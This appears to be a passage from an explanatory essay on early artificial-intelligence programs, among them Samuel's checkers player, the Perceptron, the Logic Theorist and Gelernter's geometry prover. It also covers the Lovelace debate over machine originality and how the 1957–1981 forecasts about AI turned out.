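The program became famous in 1962, the year before Bernstein's profiles appeared, when it beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut. Samuel needed a good game for the appendix of a paper in an anthology on artificial intelligence. IBM's *Research News* called Nealey a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players.

Jonathan Schaeffer, who later led the team that built the much stronger checkers program Chinook, was scathing about this in a 1997 book quoted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. Nealey did not win the state title until 1966 and had not played in any of the main championships. Using Chinook, Schaeffer found that the game was a draw until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he removed the last piece guarding his back row and gave the program a king for nothing. The program then made a serious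 mistake on move 25, which Samuel had annotated as a masterstroke. Nealey could have drawn but missed the chance.

Nealey thought the machine had played a perfect ending. He also said that all the play up to the sixteenth move had already appeared in print, except in a few places where he deliberately departed from published play. So, in his view, most of the game's original play came in the part where both sides blundered.

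In the rematch, Nealey played six games at once, mailing his moves on typed postcards to IBM's research centre, where an IBM 7094 took about a minute on average to compute each reply. After more than five months he had won one game and drawn five. He was still impressed, and remarked that "the machine's complete lack of imagination is its most formidable strength". In 1966 the program played four games each against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were contesting the world championship, and lost all eight. A later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported great improvement but conceded that the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

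Checkers was not solved until 2007, when Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012). Many people had come to believe that Samuel had already solved it. Schaeffer's program, Chinook, relied mainly on fast search and an enormous store of endgame positions, and did not try to imitate human strategy. A program can therefore play checkers very well without learning the way Samuel's did.

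### Did Samuel think it was original?

Samuel did not believe that his program had refuted Lovelace. The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Science* in 1960 that machines can go beyond their designers' limitations, and cited game-playing programs that learn as evidence. Samuel replied in the same journal that year. He denied that machines have originality or a will of their own, and wrote that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except when a machine malfunctions. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by the programmer's rules.

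Samuel was right that his program had not chosen its own goals. But "put in" is ambiguous. He put in a procedure for finding good weights, but not the weights themselves, which he did not know. Those followed from the procedure and the games the program played. His reply is a good argument that machines have no will of their own, but a weaker argument that they cannot discover something their programmers did not know.

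In 1982, a year after Bernstein profiled him, Marvin Minsky took Wiener's side in *Why People Think Computers Can't*. He blamed the Lovelace objection partly on programming languages. In FORTRAN or BASIC, a programmer writes "do this, then do that" and has to imagine each step in advance. People used to this find it hard to see how a program could do anything its author had not thought of. But Minsky wrote that "hard to imagine" is a fact about the person, not the machine. Bernstein taught his readers FORTRAN in the book's most praised chapter, which may have made Lovelace's view seem more obvious than it is.

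Minsky contrasted this with programs made of rules that apply whenever a certain situation comes up. The programmer specifies what should happen in each kind of situation, but not when it will occur. With a method for judging whether one state is better than another, such a program can solve problems that its author cannot. Minsky compared this to climbing a hill in the dark by always stepping upwards. The climber can get stuck on a small peak, though he thought that people usually do too. If a program also remembered its past and looked for methods that had worked on similar problems, its programmer would know so little about what it would meet or remember that saying it did only what it was told would make "no sense at all". He admitted that researchers were only beginning to write programs like this.

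Minsky made the more provocative claim that creativity does not exist as a separate ability. In his view, outstanding thinkers combine ordinary skills unusually well, perhaps because they have become better at learning how to learn. Other people call the result creative because they don't understand how it came about. If Minsky was right, this might explain Samuel's denial, because Samuel knew exactly how his program worked, so nothing it did could look creative to him. It also makes the argument hard to settle, because a move that seems original to Nealey can be routine to Samuel.

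An expert's judgement is therefore worth more than a spectator's surprise. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. That is hard to reconcile with Lovelace's view that a machine can only help people use what they already know.

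## What could the programs of the early 1960s do, and what did Bernstein expect of them?

It is unclear which programs *The Analytical Engine* discusses. Neither Kirkus Reviews nor the library summary of Bernstein's book mentions a program that played games or proved theorems. The most likely candidate is the Perceptron, a machine that learned to recognize shapes. In his 1981 profile of Marvin Minsky, Bernstein recalled talking to its inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, a few years after Rosenblatt built the first one in 1959. This conversation could well have been part of his research for the book.

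Several other programs had attracted attention by 1963. They suggest what evidence was available to Bernstein, whether or not he wrote about them.

### The Perceptron

Rosenblatt's machine had a grid of 400 photocells that served as its retina. Behind them were 512 "associator" units, each wired at random to as many as forty photocells. An associator passed on a signal only if the combined signal reaching it was strong enough. A last set of units gave the machine's answer.

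Rosenblatt showed the machine a letter A, then the same letter moved or distorted. If the answer changed, he adjusted the electronics to suppress the wrong response, and after enough adjustments the machine recognized the letter. He conjectured that if any setting of the connections could perform a particular recognition task, this procedure would eventually find one. Minsky didn't believe him at first, but the conjecture was later proved.

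The theorem doesn't help when no setting of the Perceptron can do the task. Minsky told Bernstein that the machine could tell an E from an F on a clean background but failed when there were other lines nearby. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert published a book on what Perceptrons cannot do, and the book stopped most work on the machines for a decade. By 1981 Minsky thought it had been overkill.

### Why programs needed heuristics

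Most researchers wrote programs for ordinary computers instead. A program could in principle choose a chess move by following every continuation to the end of the game. Bernstein put the number of possibilities at about 10^120. A computer that checked one every billionth of a second would need 10^111 seconds to check them all, and the universe is only about 10^17 seconds old. Finding a proof presents the same difficulty, because a mathematician can take many steps from any point and most lead nowhere.

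Programmers therefore used heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing a solution. For example, a chess player can save time by looking only at checks and captures, but will sometimes miss a quiet winning move. Burck (1964) wrote in the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?* that most if not all artificial-intelligence research involved heuristic programming.

### The Logic Theorist

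Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote one of the first heuristic programs, the Logic Theorist, in 1956. They designed it to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from a few axioms of logic. The program ran at the RAND Corporation on a copy of the computer that John von Neumann had built at the Institute for Advanced Study.

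The program worked backwards from its goal, the theorem it was trying to prove. It first looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem that it could turn into the goal by replacing some of the letters. If it found none, it looked for a known result that would reduce the goal to a different one, called a subgoal. To prove B, for example, it could take a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and try to prove A. To prove "A implies C", it could take a known theorem "A implies B" and try to prove "B implies C".

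A small example is "p implies p". It needs a proof, even though it looks obvious, because it is not one of the axioms in *Principia*. Two of the axioms are "q implies (p or q)" and "(p or p) implies p".

1. Neither axiom turns into "p implies p", whatever the program puts in place of the letters.
2. With p in place of q, the first axiom becomes "p implies (p or p)". This starts with p, as the goal does.
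3. It is therefore enough to prove "(p or p) implies p".
4. That is the second axiom, so the proof is complete.

There is hardly any search with two axioms, but the possibilities multiply quickly when there are dozens of earlier theorems to try, because each may produce a new subgoal. The program reduced the possibilities by trying only theorems that resembled the goal in certain ways.

Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the Logic Theorist the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*, and it proved 38 of them. Burck reports that at least one proof was shorter and more "elegant" than Russell and Whitehead's own. The theorems were easy by a mathematician's standards, and a computer could have checked each one by trying every combination of true and false. The logician Hao Wang soon wrote a program that used a systematic method to prove all of them, and many more, within minutes. The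 Logic Theorist is more interesting as an early attempt to search for a proof roughly as a person does.

### Gelernter's geometry program

A person proving a theorem in geometry can also use a diagram. Herbert Gelernter, a young physicist at IBM, used diagrams in a program that was proving theorems by 1959. Like the Logic Theorist, the program worked backwards, but it tested subgoals against a diagram, stored as a list of coordinates for the points, before trying to prove them.

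Suppose the program has to show that two lines are equal in length. One way is to show that they are matching sides of congruent triangles, which have the same shape and size. A figure with half a dozen points may contain many pairs of triangles to try, but the program can work out the lengths from the coordinates and discard any pair that is obviously unequal.

The diagram could show that a subgoal was false, but not that it was true. Two triangles might match in one drawing by accident, so the program still had to prove that they were congruent. But a theorem has to hold in every figure that fits its assumptions, so a subgoal that failed in even one such figure couldn't follow from them. Rounding errors aside, the program could discard that subgoal without missing a valid proof, which is unusual for a heuristic.

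The program's most famous proof shows that an isosceles triangle has equal base angles. In the triangle ABC, B is at the top and AB equals BC.

1. Compare the triangle with its mirror image, which amounts to reading the corners once as A, B, C and once as C, B, A.
2. Side AB of the first triangle matches side CB of the second. They are equal by assumption.
3. Side BC matches side BA, and they are equal for the same reason.
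4. The angle between these sides is the angle at B in both cases.
5. Two sides and the angle between them match, so the triangles are congruent. The angle at A therefore equals the angle at C.

Unlike Euclid's proof, this one needs no extra lines. Pappus of Alexandria found it some six hundred years after Euclid and about sixteen centuries before the computer, though people sometimes say a computer invented it.

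Minsky, who had never heard of the short proof, rediscovered it in the summer of 1956 at the Dartmouth conference, which gave the new field of artificial intelligence its name. He was working through the steps of an imaginary program on paper. He expected a long search for the textbook proof and "nearly jumped out of" his chair when the short one appeared. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM was impressed and recruited Gelernter to write a real program, which found the same proof.

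Minsky told Bernstein that "my machine's originality had emerged from its ignorance". A person sees only one triangle and finds it odd to compare it with itself, but nobody had told the machine that ABC and CBA were the same. This is a good but slight example against the Lovelace objection. Minsky got a proof he did not know from rules he had written himself, but neither he nor the imaginary program could prove the next theorem he tried, about a triangle with two angle bisectors of equal length.

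### Chess before 1964

In 1950 Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories described how a computer could play chess by looking ahead and scoring positions, the method Samuel's checkers program later used. Turing wrote a chess program in 1951 but had no computer to run it, so people carried out its instructions by hand, and it lost to a weak player. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos ran a program that beat a weak player at simplified chess, with 36 squares and no bishops.

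Alex Bernstein, an IBM programmer, and his colleagues wrote the first program to play full chess on a computer. He is easy to confuse with Jeremy Bernstein, especially because a bibliography reproduced by Ptak (2011) lists Alex's two 1958 articles on the program under "A. Bernstein". The program ran on an IBM 704, which did 42,000 operations a second.

The chess program picked seven plausible moves at each turn and ignored the rest. It looked two moves ahead for each side, or four turns in all, so a full search ended in 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401 positions. If it had considered thirty moves at every turn, it would have had to score 810,000 positions. Jeremy Bernstein described the result as passable amateur chess.

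Considering only seven moves was risky because the program could never play the eighth move on its list, however good it was. Bernstein's favorite example of human chess shows the problem, although he used it to make a point about later programs. In 1956 Bobby Fischer, aged thirteen, gave up his queen on the seventeenth move of a game against Donald Byrne and delivered checkmate twenty-four moves later. A rule for choosing plausible moves would probably have rejected the sacrifice, since losing a queen is usually disastrous.

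Chess programs had improved little by October 1964. Burck wrote that none could play much better than an advanced novice, because chess is vastly more complex than checkers and nobody had yet given it enough time or thought.

### Calculus, analogies and word problems

Minsky's students at MIT were meanwhile writing programs that did school and college work. In 1961 James Slagle finished SAINT, which solved first-year college calculus problems. It had 26 standard results and 18 methods for turning a hard problem into easier ones. Slagle gave it 86 solvable problems and it solved 84, about as fast as an MIT freshman.

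In 1963 Thomas Evans completed a program for the analogy questions in intelligence tests, where the task is to find the figure that is related to C as B is to A. The program worked out how to change A into B, then looked for a figure it could get from C in the same way. It did about as well as an intelligent high-school student. Minsky said this irritated people, who felt that a machine was not "really" exercising an ability if someone could program that ability. The critics had some reason to be cautious, because Evans typed in a description of each figure, so the program did not have to see the figures or decide which lines belonged together.

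Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT, completed in 1964, solved algebra problems stated in ordinary English. In a simplified example, a car gets 15 miles per gallon, the distance between two cities is 250 miles, and the problem is to find how many gallons the trip takes. STUDENT treated each sentence as an equation, "is" as an equals sign and "per" as division, without using the meaning of "gallon" or "car". If x is the distance and y the amount of gas, then x/y = 15 and x = 250, so y is 250/15, or about 16.7 gallons.

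Another program, by Bertram Raphael, could work out how many fingers a boy has from facts about boys and hands. When someone asked it who was President of the United States, it replied, "Statement form not recognized." Each of these programs did one narrow job and could answer only the kind of question its author had chosen. Minsky still found the childish programs more impressive than the one that did calculus, because they had to combine several kinds of knowledge.

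### The ten-year predictions

Simon expected much more within a decade. In a 1957 speech, which he and Newell published the following year, he predicted that within ten years:

- a computer would be world chess champion;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem;
- a computer would write music of aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

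According to Burck, he still stood by these predictions in 1964, with three years left for them to come true. Minsky was almost as bold, telling Fortune that in thirty years computers would in many ways be smarter than people. He thought there might be something that could carry on a reasonable conversation in ten years, but he warned that "if we loaf, we may never have it".

Samuel was the main sceptic in the article. He argued that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than doing the intelligent thing oneself, so people would stay in control. Yet he expected programs to write other programs and design more powerful machines, once people had shown them how. He also thought that in about twenty years business people might discuss problems with computers almost as they did with other employees. He disagreed with Simon and Minsky more about control than about what computers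 would be able to do.

Samuel accepted that someone might get around his argument by copying the brain, but thought it highly unlikely. Burck illustrated the difficulty by citing an estimate that the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion, at five cents per cell and one cent per connection. But he also gave the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which comes to about $10.5 billion at those prices. The larger figure is right only if every cell is connected to every other.

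According to Burck, Fortune's readers feared that computers might cause mass unemployment, make people feel inferior by outthinking them, or tempt them to hand over moral and social decisions. He dismissed the first fear and treated the second as a question about how far research could go.

### What Bernstein expected

It is unclear whether Bernstein shared any of these hopes or fears in 1963 and 1964. The closest evidence in time is his 1966 *New Yorker* profile of the film director Stanley Kubrick, who was making *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Bernstein wrote that many experts felt certain that computers would "learn to talk and to respond to voice commands". He added that Kubrick had asked Minsky whether the abilities he planned to give his computers were likely by 2001, and was pleased to hear that they were. In the lines that Afflictor quotes, Bernstein reports the experts' confidence without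 saying whether he shares it.

Bernstein returned to the subject in 1981 with the Minsky profile and the revised edition of his book. The profile gives a much better idea of his views, though he didn't write it as an expert. He called his involvement with computers "sporadic" and said he had once taken a brief course in FORTRAN but avoided physics problems that needed a large machine. He had known Minsky for more than thirty years and plainly admired him, so it is not surprising that he wrote sympathetically about the field.

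The best chess program, Belle, already played better than all but five per cent of American tournament players, and Bernstein saw "every reason to believe" that it or a similar program would soon beat them all. He also expected programs to beat the best human players at checkers and Go, as a program by Hans Berliner had done at backgammon when it defeated the world champion 7–1 in 1979. The backgammon result was weaker evidence than it looked, because Berliner acknowledged that his program had had the better dice, according to a New York Times obituary quoted by Afflictor.

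Bernstein was much less sure about minds. He thought building a machine whose output nobody could distinguish from a person's was an enormous task, "perhaps an impossible one". Even if somebody managed it, he expected many people to insist that the machine was only simulating intelligence, and he could not see what would settle the argument. He thought even a complete map of the brain would not settle it, because the map would stare at us "as mutely as the grains of sand in a desert" unless someone could also explain what the parts did. He concluded that nobody could be sure how minds and computers would finally compare until people better understood what computers could do.

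Bernstein's worry was closest to Fortune's second fear. He asked what would become of people's sense of their own worth, and whether they would feel more alienated as machines took over activities that people had kept for themselves. But he also considered the possibility that learning to communicate with machines would help people communicate with one another.

### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Made by | Due | What happened |
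|---|---|---|---|
| Computer as world chess champion | Simon, 1957 | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Important new theorem | Simon, 1957 | 1967 | AI systems were proving major conjectures by 2026 |
| Reasonable conversation | Minsky, 1964 | 1974 | Language models managed it in the 2020s |
| Machines win at checkers, chess and Go | Bernstein, 1981 | Soon | 1994, 1997 and 2016 |

The program Chinook took the checkers title in 1994, after the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of illness. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess three years later, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, in 2016. Bernstein was right about all three games, although Go took thirty-five years, longer than "soon" suggests. Simon's other two predictions are harder to judge. Whether a piece of music has aesthetic value is a matter of taste,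 and many psychologists now use computer models, but most theories in psychology are still not programs.

Chess programs did not improve mainly by learning to think like masters. Berliner first tried to make a computer reason its way to a good move, but later decided that examining as many moves as possible would always work better. Murray Campbell, who worked with him, went on to help design Deep Blue. Computers came to hold conversations through language models, which are neural networks and distant, far larger relatives of the Perceptron. Burck had described the Perceptron as belonging to the less productive branch of the field.

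Theorem proving took longest. The Logic Theorist and Gelernter's program proved results that were already in textbooks. OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. Simon's second prediction has therefore come true about sixty years late.
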